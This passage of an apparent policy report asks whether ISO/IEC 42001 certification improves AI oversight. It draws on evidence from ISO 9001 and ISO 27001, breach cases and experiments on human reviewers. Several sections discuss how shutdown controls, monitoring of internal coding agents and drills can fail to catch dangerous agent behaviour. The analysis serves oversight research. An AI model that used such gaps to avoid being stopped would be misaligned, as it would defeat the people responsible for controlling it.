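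The demand passes along the supply chain. In AWS's original announcement, an executive at the data company Snowflake said AWS's certificate helps Snowflake's own customers trust its products. Thunai had to obtain audit rights and data-processing agreements from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it describes this step as a major delay. A large developer with a certificate can answer many such requests with one document. Microsoft promotes its certificate to customers partly as a way to speed up their compliance.

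Regulation is another reason companies seek certification. KPMG (2026), announcing its Canadian firm's certification, says boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI. It adds that the process gave it experience to share with clients facing the same questions. Because KPMG sells advice on AI governance, the certificate also serves as a qualification for that work.

A company that seeks certification to win customers may also care about oversight, and one that expects awkward questions from a bank's risk department has a good reason to prepare proper answers. Still, these motives suggest that developers with and without a certificate differ mainly in who their customers are. A developer with poor oversight will probably want a certificate if it sells to banks and hospitals, while one with excellent oversight may see no need for it if it gives its models away or sells mainly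 to individuals. Knowing that a developer applied is therefore weak evidence that it oversees its AI better than others do.

The same motives affect the choice of scope. Customers ask about the products they buy, so a developer gains most by certifying those. Hardly any customers ask in their questionnaires who watches the agents that write the developer's own code, and including those agents in the scope would add auditor days and risk a nonconformity. A developer that follows its commercial interest would leave them out, even though a failure there could affect every product it sells.

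Buyers could change this by asking about scope, but their purchasing systems may discourage it. IAF (2025) promotes a link that feeds certificate data from CertSearch into companies' procurement software, which makes forged and expired certificates easier to catch. But if the software checks only whether a supplier has a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a developer that paid for a much shorter audit of one chatbot gets the same result as a developer that certified everything from training to internal use.

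## What certification to ISO 9001 has shown about quality

Companies have held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for only about three years, which is too short to show whether certification improves how they oversee AI. ISO 9001 shares most of its structure with ISO/IEC 42001 and has a far longer record. It belongs to the ISO 9000 series on quality, which dates from 1986, and many older studies call it ISO 9000. Researchers have compared thousands of certified firms with uncertified ones, mostly on sales, profits and wages, which are easier to find out than how many faulty products a firm makes.

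### Better firms, or firms made better

Suppose researchers count defective brakes at factories that get ISO 9001 certificates and at factories that never apply for them.

| Factories | Defect rate before | Defect rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 point |
| Never certified | 3.0% | 2.5% | −0.5 point |

The certified factories end up 1.5 percentage points ahead of the others. They were one point ahead before they applied, which is a selection effect, because better factories were more likely to seek certification. The half-point they gained afterwards is a treatment effect, meaning certification caused it, provided they would otherwise have improved only as much as the others.

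It is hard to know whether certified firms would have improved without certification. A factory may apply for certification because it has just hired an ambitious production manager, who also replaces the worst machines. Its defects would fall faster than its rivals' even if certification did nothing. Random assignment would solve this problem, as it did in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors. But the World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance*, a review of 28 quantitative studies, found no randomised trial of certification.

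Selection matters for some decisions but not others. A carmaker choosing a brake supplier only needs certified factories to be better, whatever the reason. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification itself improves factories. Compulsory certification would also weaken the selection effect, because careless factories would have to apply too.

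Some published differences between certified and uncertified firms are so large that selection probably explains much of them. The World Bank cites research by Goedhuys and Mohnen in 55 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, which linked international management certificates to 75% higher labour productivity in manufacturing. It is more likely that already productive firms got certified, perhaps because they had foreign customers, than that certification raised productivity by that much.

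Among listed European companies, however, those with weaker economic performance have been more likely to adopt ISO 9001 and similar standards, apparently to become more efficient. Because of this selection, a simple comparison with other companies could make certification look useless even if it helped.

### Profits at American manufacturers

Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) tried to separate the two effects in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*. They linked the accounts of 7,238 listed manufacturers to a registry of certificates, which took over two years because the two databases had no common company identifier. Between 1990 and 1997, 1,103 of these manufacturers received at least one certificate. They had enough data and suitable comparison firms for 554 of them.

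The main measure was return on assets, which is a firm's operating income as a percentage of its assets. Two years before the year of certification, the 554 firms had an average return of 15.7%, compared with 12.7% for uncertified firms of similar size in the same industries. The 554 firms were already three percentage points ahead, usually before they had started the work of certification, which takes 6 to 18 months.

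To remove this head start, Corbett and colleagues paired each certified firm with an uncertified one in the same industry. The partner's return had to be between 90% and 110% of the certified firm's, and its assets between half and twice as large. They then calculated, for each pair:

abnormal change = change at the certified firm − change at the uncertified firm

If a certified firm's return rises from 15% to 16% while its partner's falls from 15% to 12%, the abnormal change is four points. Three years after certification, the average abnormal change was 3.9 points, about a quarter of the firms' starting return of 15.7%.

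The researchers repeated the calculation with other ways of choosing comparison firms. They matched on return, size or both, and used either the closest firm or the whole group of firms that qualified:

| Matched on industry and | Compared with | Average advantage gained | Advantage gained by the median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return and size | Closest firm | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Return and size | Group | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
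| Return only | Closest firm | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Return only | Group | 7.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Size only | Closest firm | 5.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Size only | Group | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

None of the six results is likely to be due to chance, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The average is higher than the median in every row because a minority of firms did exceptionally well.

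Most of the improvement in the main comparison came before or during the year of certification. Certified firms gained an average of 2.1 points on their partners by the end of that year, and gained no significant further advantage in any single year after it. If certification caused the gain, preparing for the first audit probably mattered more than the yearly audits that followed. A firm that has to write down how it handles defects may find that its current practice is obsolete, or that only one employee knows the procedure.

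To test another explanation, Corbett and colleagues checked whether the firms were already improving before they decided to get certified. They found only small and inconsistent signs of this in the year before the matching. When they matched on return alone, they had to some extent picked uncertified firms that were having an unusually good year and would naturally fall back, but they did not find this when they also matched on size. They concluded that preparing for certification contributed to the improvement, but accepted that other good management practices probably did too.

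The paper suggests that some firms may have a "gene for good management" that certification switches on. Certification would then have a real effect only on firms that already had the potential for good management, while other firms might pass the audit and gain little.

In many cases, the certified firms' returns rose only slightly, and the gains came mostly from a substantial fall in the comparison firms' returns. Corbett and colleagues therefore suggest that ISO 9000 helps firms maintain their profitability rather than increase it, though they are cautious because the sample shrinks in later years.

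The sample shrinks from 554 firms in the year of certification to 147 three years later. Since the accounts end in 1997, a firm needed a certificate by 1994 to be among the 147. The 3.9-point figure therefore describes early adopters, who may have had more to gain. According to the World Bank, Benner and Veloso found in 2008 that firms that adopted ISO 9000 early improved their financial performance more than later adopters did, because later certificates no longer set firms apart from competitors.

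The cost of making the goods sold is the closest thing to a measure of quality in these accounts. It was about 63% of sales at the start, and three years after certification it had fallen by 3.3 percentage points more at certified firms than at their partners. Having fewer faulty parts to scrap or repair would produce such a fall, but so would cheaper materials or higher prices, and the accounts can't show which was responsible.

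### Jobs and survival in California

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined outcomes for both employees and employers in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than similar companies that didn't.

According to the World Bank, employment at firms that adopted ISO 9001 rose by about 10 percentage points more than at matched firms, annual wages by 7.5% more and total payroll by 17.7% more. The payroll gap widened from 14% in the early years to 36% nearly a decade later. Levine and Toffel attributed these gains to training, employee involvement and the standard's requirement for continuous improvement. Their results on workplace injuries were mixed.

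The difference in survival is impressive but especially vulnerable to selection bias. A company that expects to close within two years has little reason to pay for a certificate, so some of the firms most likely to fail would never have adopted the standard. A company about to win a large customer might also get certified because that customer asks for it, and then hire more people to fill the orders. Matching on past size and growth can't fully remove such differences, because they depend on what managers expect. The adopters in California also had above-average productivity before adopting the standard.

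The injury result is a useful check on the more favourable figures for sales and payroll growth, which don't establish that a firm became safer. If certification made managers more careful about everything, one would expect clearly fewer injuries. A firm can improve in the ways its customers reward without improving much in others.

### The certificate as a signal

A certificate can be valuable to a firm even if it changes nothing about how the firm operates. Suppose a brake factory that already measures its defects can get certified for $20,000, while a disorganised one would have to spend $200,000 putting its processes in order. If the certificate brings in $100,000 of extra business, only the well-run factory gains by applying. The certificate then works as a signal that lets customers tell the two apart.

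Terlaak and King argue that ISO 9000 certification works as a signal. Corbett and colleagues describe their evidence on sales growth as partly consistent with this idea. A signal should matter most where outsiders know least, and several findings fit that expectation. Docking and Dowen found that the share prices of small American firms rose when they announced their first certificate, while those of larger firms didn't respond. The World Bank reports that across 59 developing and transition economies, certification was more strongly linked to sales growth where institutions were weak. Customers there may have few other ways to check a supplier.

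But signalling doesn't explain the American profit results very well. If the certificate worked mainly by attracting customers, sales should have improved more clearly than costs. Corbett and colleagues found a lasting improvement in production costs and only a temporary, weakly significant rise in sales growth around the time of certification.

The signal also depends on whether the disorganised factory must organise its processes to get certified. If it can instead buy a ready-made manual for $10,000 and pass the audit, it will apply too, and customers will be unable to tell the factories apart.

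### What the reviews add

The World Bank covers research on ISO 9000, the environmental standard ISO 14001, food safety and labels such as Fairtrade. Most results are favourable:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Negative | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Profits | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Productivity | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Exports | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wages | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
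| Employment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This count makes the evidence look firmer than it is. The review counts Corbett and colleagues as evidence that certification raises sales, although they found only that temporary rise. It includes only one study that found no significant effect on profits, from Indonesia, but Corbett and colleagues cite others that found no financial benefit in Brazil or Spain. In the Basque region, more profitable firms were more likely to get certified, but certification did not make them more profitable. The World Bank gave priority to recent and frequently cited research. It warns that journals may favor positive results and that some studies do not adequately address selection.

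The outcomes in the table don't include product quality. A brake factory could increase its sales, exports and payroll after certification without improving its brakes.

According to Rotterdam School of Management, Başak Manders found in meta-analyses of earlier research that ISO 9001 brings operational improvements and market advantages, but that these depend on location, sector, company size and how long a firm has been certified. Saadouni, El-Mjidi and colleagues (2026) followed 19 certified companies on the Casablanca stock exchange and matched them with uncertified ones. Financial performance improved modestly the longer a company had been certified, but repeated recertification brought no direct cumulative gain. This is weak evidence because the study covered only 19 certified companies.

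Certified firms usually do better financially than uncertified ones, but much of the difference existed before certification. There is reasonable evidence that many firms improve in some way around the time they get certified, though the evidence is stronger for costs and growth than for product quality.

### Same certificate, different daily use

Most of this research records only whether a firm has a certificate, so its averages can hide large differences between certified firms. If 100 certified factories start with the same defect rate, and 30 cut it by a third while the other 70 change nothing, the average reduction is 10%. A customer who picks one of these factories at random has a 70% chance of getting one that hasn't improved.

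The 70 factories may have passed their audits through decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a procedure but doesn't follow it in daily work. Firms can be tempted to do this because a certificate brings commercial benefits as soon as customers accept it, whereas following the procedures takes time every day. Institutional theory, a branch of organisational research, predicts that firms will fit a new practice poorly to their own work if they adopt it because of outside pressure (Naveh, Meilich and Marcus, 2006, *The effects of administrative innovation implementation on performance*).

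Outside pressure can also lead firms to follow a standard in practice. Certified firms in China complied with ISO standards more or less fully depending on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected. A firm has more reason to carry out inspections if a buyer visits the factory and may cancel the contract over skipped ones than if the buyer only asks for the certificate.

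Research on ISO 14001 also suggests that using the standard daily matters more than holding the certificate. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance, but facilities that implemented the standard well performed better. A customer could not have identified those facilities from the certificate alone.

Naveh and colleagues found that facilities performed best when they implemented ISO 9000 to an intermediate degree, and worst when they implemented it too little or too much. They studied 1,150 facilities belonging to 885 companies, all of which had adopted the standard, and compared each facility's performance with how far it had made the standard part of its routine.

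GCI Secor is an example of a company that produced too much documentation. The team introducing ISO 9000 there examined so many existing procedures that it was "swimming in processes". A year after certification, staff concluded that they had gone overboard and that the amount of documentation was paralysing employees, although an auditor reviewing documents would have found plenty of them.

Naveh and colleagues also cite hospital research by Katz-Navon and others, which found that excessive safety procedures made care less safe because they interrupted staff's daily work. This finding is more relevant to human oversight than anything in a factory's accounts. If a lender made its credit officers fill in a twenty-question form for every proposed refusal, they might have too little time left to read the applicant's file, even though the log would look excellent.

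How firms used the standard after adopting it also mattered. ISO 9000 was associated with better performance at facilities that kept adjusting it to their own work, and at those that used it to rethink how they did business. A credit department that kept adjusting its procedure might notice after a month that officers were missing mistakes on self-employed applicants, and change both the training and the form. If the department treated the procedure as finished once the auditor had approved it, officers would go on missing those mistakes.

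These findings don't prove that moderate implementation causes good performance. Naveh and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may put more and more effort into a standard because it is struggling. Some of the poor results at facilities with extensive implementation could therefore have preceded that effort.

### What carries over to AI oversight

American manufacturers improved while preparing for their first ISO 9001 certificate, which is the best reason for optimism about ISO/IEC 42001. Preparing for an AI audit could likewise lead a lender to fix gaps in its review of loan refusals, including some the auditor would have missed.

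However, a manufacturer has a financial reason to maintain good quality control, and a lender may not have the same reason to review refusals carefully. A defective brake costs the factory money when an inspector scraps it, a customer returns it or someone sues. When a credit officer wrongly confirms a refusal, the lender loses the interest on a loan that the applicant would have repaid, but no one records that loss because the loan was never made. The ten minutes an officer spends on each file do show up in the monthly wage bill. A lender watching only its costs could conclude that faster reviews were an improvement.

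This also makes the effect of certification harder to study. Corbett and colleagues could use published financial accounts because quality problems eventually affect costs, but such accounts would show very little about missed interventions. A lender whose officers stopped reading files might even report higher profits for a while, as might an AI developer that cut the staff who watch its internal agents.

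The evidence from China raises the question of who would check that the people assigned to monitor an AI system actually do so. A bank that buys an AI product can test its outputs and ask how quickly the supplier responds to a fault, but it can't see whether anyone watched the training run. A refused loan applicant has even less influence. The applicant can't inspect the review desk or threaten to withdraw a large contract, as a carmaker buying brakes could. A company has more freedom to keep a procedure on paper only when neither its customers nor the people affected can check what happens.

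Early ISO 9000 results may also overstate the benefits of later certification. If companies that got certified early gained more than those that followed, the first AI developers and lenders to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may do better than the average certified company will in ten years. By then, many companies will have sought certification because a customer required it.

Researchers could avoid some of the weaknesses of the ISO 9001 studies by measuring oversight directly. They could pair lenders that plan to seek certification with similar lenders that don't, then plant 100 mistaken refusals in each lender's review queue a year before certification and another 100 a year after it. If officers at the certified lenders went from reversing 40 of the mistakes to reversing 60, while those at the other lenders went from 30 to 35, the certified lenders' lead would have grown from 10 to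 25. Selection would explain the original 10. Certification could explain some or all of the additional 15, but so could other improvements at those lenders in the meantime.

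## What certification to ISO 27001 has shown about security

ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, is a better guide to ISO/IEC 42001 than ISO 9001 is, because a company can have weak security or weak oversight of AI for years without losing any money. With security, the loss comes only when somebody breaks in. However, there is less research on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 than on those of ISO 9001.

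### Why security is the closer precedent

Like the AI standard, ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation choose its controls based on its own risk assessment, as the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) explains. An appendix lists controls, often in general terms. The control on secure authentication calls for login technologies and procedures that fit the organisation's access policy, but doesn't mention a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Two software firms can therefore hold the same certificate with logins of very different strength.

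Software firms hold many of these certificates. DNV (2026), for example, certified Iptor Sweden for providing cloud services and business software.

Security controls also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them. A brake inspector who catches 99 defects in 100 is doing well, but an intruder looks for the one login in 100 that is unprotected. Years may pass before anyone tries that login. An emergency stop for an AI system is similar in that a developer may rarely need to use it. The lender's review of refusals is more like brake inspection, because the model makes mistakes every week.

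### Firms' finances after certification

Most research on ISO/IEC 27001 uses event studies, which compare a firm's results around a particular date with the results otherwise expected. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Lu, 2012) compared the operating performance and share returns of certified firms in the United States and several European countries with those of similar uncertified firms. It matched each certified firm first with a single firm and then with a group, and found no evidence of a benefit on either measure. Lu suggests that customers see good security as an obligation and don't reward it. Most of the certificates also covered only part of the firm, which outsiders may have taken as a half-hearted commitment.

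*An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011) also found that share prices did not react when firms announced certification. After breaches, share prices reacted no differently for certified firms than for uncertified ones. If investors had thought certified firms contain breaches better, their shares should have held up better.

By contrast, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* reports an experiment in which 202 online participants reacted less negatively to a breach if the company had a certificate from an independent body. The certificate may help less if the certification body is connected to the company's financial auditor. People may give a certificate more weight in an experiment that draws their attention to it than they would when trading shares.

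None of these studies measures security. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) points out that complying with a security standard may reduce losses from breaches, but may also win a firm business and improve its reputation and processes. A rise in profits could come from any of these. Certification could also prevent breaches without moving the share price if investors already expected the firm to be secure or the breaches would have cost it little.

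### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

There appears to be no good study comparing how often certified and uncertified firms are breached. The closest is a student thesis by Pandey, which compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas that matter most for preventing breaches.

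Because Pandey selected organisations that had been breached, the thesis can't show how often certified firms avoid breaches. Suppose 4 of the 40 organisations (10%) were certified. That would be encouraging if 20% of comparable organisations held certificates, but alarming if only 2% did.

The same problem affects a claim by PECB, which sells ISO training, that none of the companies that had the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015 was certified. PECB's own figures imply that only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014. If one in twenty comparable companies was certified and certification made no difference, there would still be a 36% chance that none of twenty breached companies was certified.

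A proper comparison would need many firms because serious breaches are rare. Suppose 3% of uncertified firms have a serious breach each year, and the rate among certified firms is a third lower, at 2%. A one-year study would need about 3,800 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

The researchers would also need to know about the breaches. Heaton (2026), in *Record breach reports to the ICO*, writes that organisations reported a record 1,371 breaches caused by attacks to Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), between July and September 2026. The ICO warns that its figures include only incidents that organisations discovered and then reported. If certified firms are better at noticing intruders, they could look worse in such figures while actually being safer, as in this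 invented example:

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Breaches that happened | 40 | 60 |
| Share noticed and reported | 90% | 50% |
| Breaches in the official figures | 36 | 30 |

Certified firms may also be more attractive targets. A company that holds millions of medical records is more likely to have customers who demand a certificate, and more likely to interest criminals. Some companies probably seek certification because they have just had a breach, which further confuses any comparison with uncertified firms.

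Narrow scopes make it hard to decide what counts as a breach at a certified firm. *Business Impacts of International Standards for Information Security Management* examined six companies in Britain and the Netherlands. Two had certified the whole company and four only specific departments. If an intruder gets in through a department outside the certificate's scope, the breach is not evidence about the audit, but a researcher with only a list of certified companies would count it against certification.

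Insurers might be able to do better, because they could ask every client for its certificate and scope, and they learn about many breaches through claims. They would still have to allow for differences in clients' size and in how attractive they are to attackers.

### Equifax

Without breach rates, individual cases are the main evidence on what certification audits miss. In 2017 hackers obtained personal information on 143 million consumers from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a trade association's summary of a news report, gives the timeline. Equifax's IT team learned on 9 March of a flaw in Apache Struts, a software package the company used. The team had instructions to fix it within 48 hours but didn't. Hackers got in through the flaw on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice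 until 29 July.

EY CertifyPoint had audited and certified Equifax's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting hacks. On this account, the certificate covered the processes that failed.

An audit before 9 March couldn't have found this missing update, because the warning had not arrived yet. But it could have found a habit of late updates if the auditor had checked whether staff dealt with each of the last 25 urgent warnings in time.

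Detection had also failed. According to Tech Monitor, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains. These certificates are digital files used to set up encrypted connections and are unrelated to ISO certification. Without a valid one, a monitoring tool may be unable to read encrypted traffic even while it is running. A list sorted by expiry date would have shown any certificates that had already expired by the time of the audit. The committee also rejected Equifax's argument that one technician was to blame, which matters because an audit of a management system is supposed to find failings that go beyond one person.

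Equifax later reported that its certificate, which its customers had required, had been suspended, but by then the certificate could no longer protect them. EY CertifyPoint belonged to Ernst & Young, which also audited Equifax's accounts. BIIA notes that financial auditors rely on ISO certificates when they assess the computer systems behind a company's accounts, so Ernst & Young may have been relying on its own subsidiary's work.

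### PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep records on pupils, parents and staff. In December 2024 an intruder used a contractor's stolen login to enter PowerSource, the company's customer support portal, and from there reached schools' records. The breach affected more than 700,000 people in Alberta alone. PowerSchool learned of the breach when it received a ransom demand, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

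In this case the certificate's scope was broad enough. PowerSchool told the Alberta commissioner that A-LIGN had audited it for ISO/IEC 27001 recertification in March 2024, nine months before the breach, and that the audit included PowerSource.

The commissioner's report describes basic weaknesses. A password alone was enough to log in to PowerSource. A feature that gave PowerSchool's support staff remote access to schools' records was on by default, and some schools didn't know it existed. The stolen password had nine lowercase letters and one digit. PowerSchool argued that this was a complex password. The commissioner replied that NIST guidance calls for at least fifteen characters when a password is the only protection, and that PowerSchool's policy required only eight.

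An auditor could have found most of these weaknesses quickly by reading the password policy, watching an employee log in, and asking which settings were on by default. Without the audit report, outsiders can't tell whether A-LIGN missed, reported or accepted them. If PowerSchool had judged a password sufficient and followed its own access policy, an auditor could have accepted the login as meeting the control on secure authentication. The commissioner read the same standard more strictly and concluded that PowerSource needed a second factor.

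PowerSchool had also commissioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. The certificate covered the PowerSource portal, but the company's SOC 2 report did not, and neither did the penetration test, which was the exercise most likely to expose the portal's weak login. Logs later showed that somebody had used the stolen login as early as August 2024, four months before the main attack.

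In its *Letter of Commitment to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2025), PowerSchool promised to provide proof by 31 March 2026 that it had again obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certification. The letter doesn't mention any suspension of its earlier certification. PowerSchool also agreed to provide an independent security firm's assessment of how effective its safeguards were and how well it could prevent, detect and respond to breaches. Canada's privacy commissioner evidently wanted the certificate but did not consider it enough.

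The certificate did not relieve the schools of responsibility either. Their contracts promised third-party audits and alignment with ISO/IEC 27001. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta thought it reasonable for the schools to rely on the measures PowerSchool had promised, but still held them accountable when PowerSchool fell short.

### How much a breach counts against the standard

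ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing risk and doesn't promise that nothing will go wrong, so one breach at a certified organisation doesn't prove that certification is useless. If one in a hundred of the roughly 97,000 certificate holders in 2024 had a serious breach each year, there would be about 970 such breaches a year, even if certification had halved the risk. Finding out whether it had would require comparing breach rates in certified and uncertified organisations.

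The defence is weaker for the failures at PowerSchool. An auditor is supposed to notice a support portal that opens with a ten-character password, but has little to answer for when an intruder gets in through a flaw nobody knew about. Either the auditor didn't look closely enough, or the standard allowed a weak login, or PowerSchool didn't act on a finding. Any of these could also happen in an audit of AI oversight. How often they happen is unknown, because people investigate certified companies much more thoroughly after a disaster than before one.

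### Controls that are rarely called on

The lender's auditor can sample thousands of reviewed refusals. If an AI developer has never had to stop a running agent in an emergency, its auditor has no comparable records to sample and can only read the shutdown procedure, ask who is on duty, and look at the results of any drills. Even if the developer has had no serious incident in three years, it could have been lucky.

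Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one of the developer's AI systems will cause serious harm unless someone stops it. A working stop control always prevents the harm, and a broken one never does. A developer with a broken control would still have a 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, chance of getting through three years without an incident. In general, *n* years without an incident multiply the odds that the control works by

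1 ÷ (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *q* is the yearly chance of needing it. The rarer the emergency, the closer this is to 1, and the less the clean record is worth.

A drill can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose that developers with a working control pass 95% of realistic drills, and those with a broken one pass 10%. For someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the control works or doesn't:

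| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| Three years without an incident | 1.17 | 54% |
| Ten years without an incident | 1.67 | 63% |
| One realistic drill passed | 9.5 | 90% |

One passed drill would therefore be stronger evidence that a control works than ten years without an incident, but it wouldn't prove that the control is reliable. A control that fails one time in seven would still pass twenty drills in a row about 5% of the time.

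The drill also has to be realistic. If managers announce it for a Tuesday morning, when the engineer who built the shutdown tool is at her desk, passing is weak evidence that staff could stop the agents on a Saturday night. Stopping two hundred agents that are halfway through changing the company's code is also harder than stopping one in a test environment.

People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and two fines that did not depend on certification show how this can fail. Sweden's privacy regulator fined Miljödata, a company that handles sick-leave records, after an intruder spent three days in its systems in August 2025. *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Miljödata monitored its systems, but mainly for performance and availability. The first alarm came after the intruder had encrypted several servers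 and the services started to produce errors. An AI developer could make the same mistake by monitoring whether its agents are running and how fast, but not what they are doing.

The other fine was against the genetic-testing company 23andMe. An attacker tried stolen passwords on its customers' accounts for at least five months, and the company missed several signs of the attack. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) imposed a fine of £2.31 million, partly because 23andMe had no appropriate process for regularly testing whether its security measures would work against such an attack.

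Suppose a developer's monitoring detects half of all dangerous behaviour by its agents, the person on duty decides to act in time in 80% of those cases, and the shutdown tool then works 95% of the time. The developer would stop the agent in 38% of emergencies (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95). An auditor who watched an engineer use the shutdown tool would see only the last step. To test all three, the developer could have an agent do something harmless but forbidden, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop it.

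## Whether oversight that follows procedure also works

The lender's audit goes well if the log shows that credit officers opened every proposed refusal, spent ten minutes on it and recorded a decision. Applicants benefit only if the officers also reverse refusals that are wrong. In experiments, people reviewing AI recommendations have often failed to correct the AI's faults, sometimes because they followed it too readily and sometimes because they overrode it for poor reasons.

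### What a reviewer needs

To intervene effectively, a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and a motive. An auditor can check some of these much more easily than others.

| Condition | At the lender | What an auditor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Officers see the whole file, know the model's weak spots and learn how past decisions turned out | The screen officers use, their training material, and any feedback they get |
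| Time | Officers have ten minutes per file, not forty seconds | Workload, staffing and logged reading times |
| Competence | Officers can recognise a wrongful refusal | Courses and experience; skill only through a test |
| Authority | A reversal takes effect without a manager's approval | The written rule, and whether past reversals took effect |
| Motive | Officers lose nothing by disagreeing with the model | Bonuses and targets; pressure from managers only if officers mention it |

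Lack of time is a common problem. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An auditor can detect this by dividing the overseers' working hours by the number of cases they review.

Officers' motives are harder to judge. An auditor can read a bonus scheme that rewards officers for closing files quickly, but no document will record that the head of lending shows displeasure whenever somebody reverses a refusal. Competence is also easy to overestimate, because an officer can pass a course on the model's weaknesses and still miss them in a real file.

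### Why reversals alone prove little

The lender with strong review wants its officers to reverse at least 80% of planted mistakes. An officer who reversed every refusal would score 100% but be useless as a reviewer, so the lender also needs to know how often officers reverse correct refusals.

If *m* is the share of proposed refusals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong refusals that officers reverse, and *f* the share of right refusals that they reverse, then

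share of correct final decisions = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + *m* × *h*

With one proposed refusal in ten wrong, the results look like this:

| Review | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Selective | 60% | 2% | 94% |
| Eager | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 66% |

The selective and eager officers catch the same number of mistakes, but the eager ones leave the lender with more bad decisions than it would have had without any review. To improve on the model, officers must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. This becomes harder as the model gets better. If only one refusal in fifty were wrong, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

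The formula treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious. An applicant might accept several bad loans by the lender to prevent one wrongful refusal, but the lender probably would not. Either way, an auditor who sees many reversals in the log can conclude that officers have the authority to override the model, but not that they use that authority well.

### Professionals who overrode the AI

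The largest of these experiments, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by an AI system in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

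Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen added well or repaid generously. The researchers varied the help they got:

| Group | Participants | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | None |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | From a model that ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | From a model that used both, and favoured men and Germans |

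Participants chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. Choosing at random would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either model, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. The advice still affected whom they chose. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

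Both results can be true because a slight influence on each choice moves the average over thousands of choices. If people choose the woman in 52% of mixed pairs on their own, advice that lowers that share by five points would turn a small preference for women into a small preference for men. An auditor reading the log would see professionals disagreeing with the AI almost half the time, which looks like independent judgement, and would see the AI's bias only in the totals.

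A warning didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had told participants that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A lender could likewise train its officers on the model's faults and keep attendance records for the auditor, yet see little change in the officers' decisions.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The experts and policymakers the researchers consulted thought it was more important to assess real outcomes than compliance with rules.

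EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, says human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It didn't test the AI deciding alone, but the generic AI strongly favoured men. People followed that AI only a little more than half the time, so they probably discriminated less than it would have. They weakened its bias mostly by ignoring its advice, even when the advice was good.

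The setting was also artificial. Participants earned a few euros, judged strangers on six characteristics and had no time to become familiar with the model. Credit officers who work with one model for years might do better or might just get used to accepting its output.

### Reviewers who followed the AI

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that found much stronger reliance on AI. The 528 participants each chose three of five candidates to interview for a job. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Each participant made one selection without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

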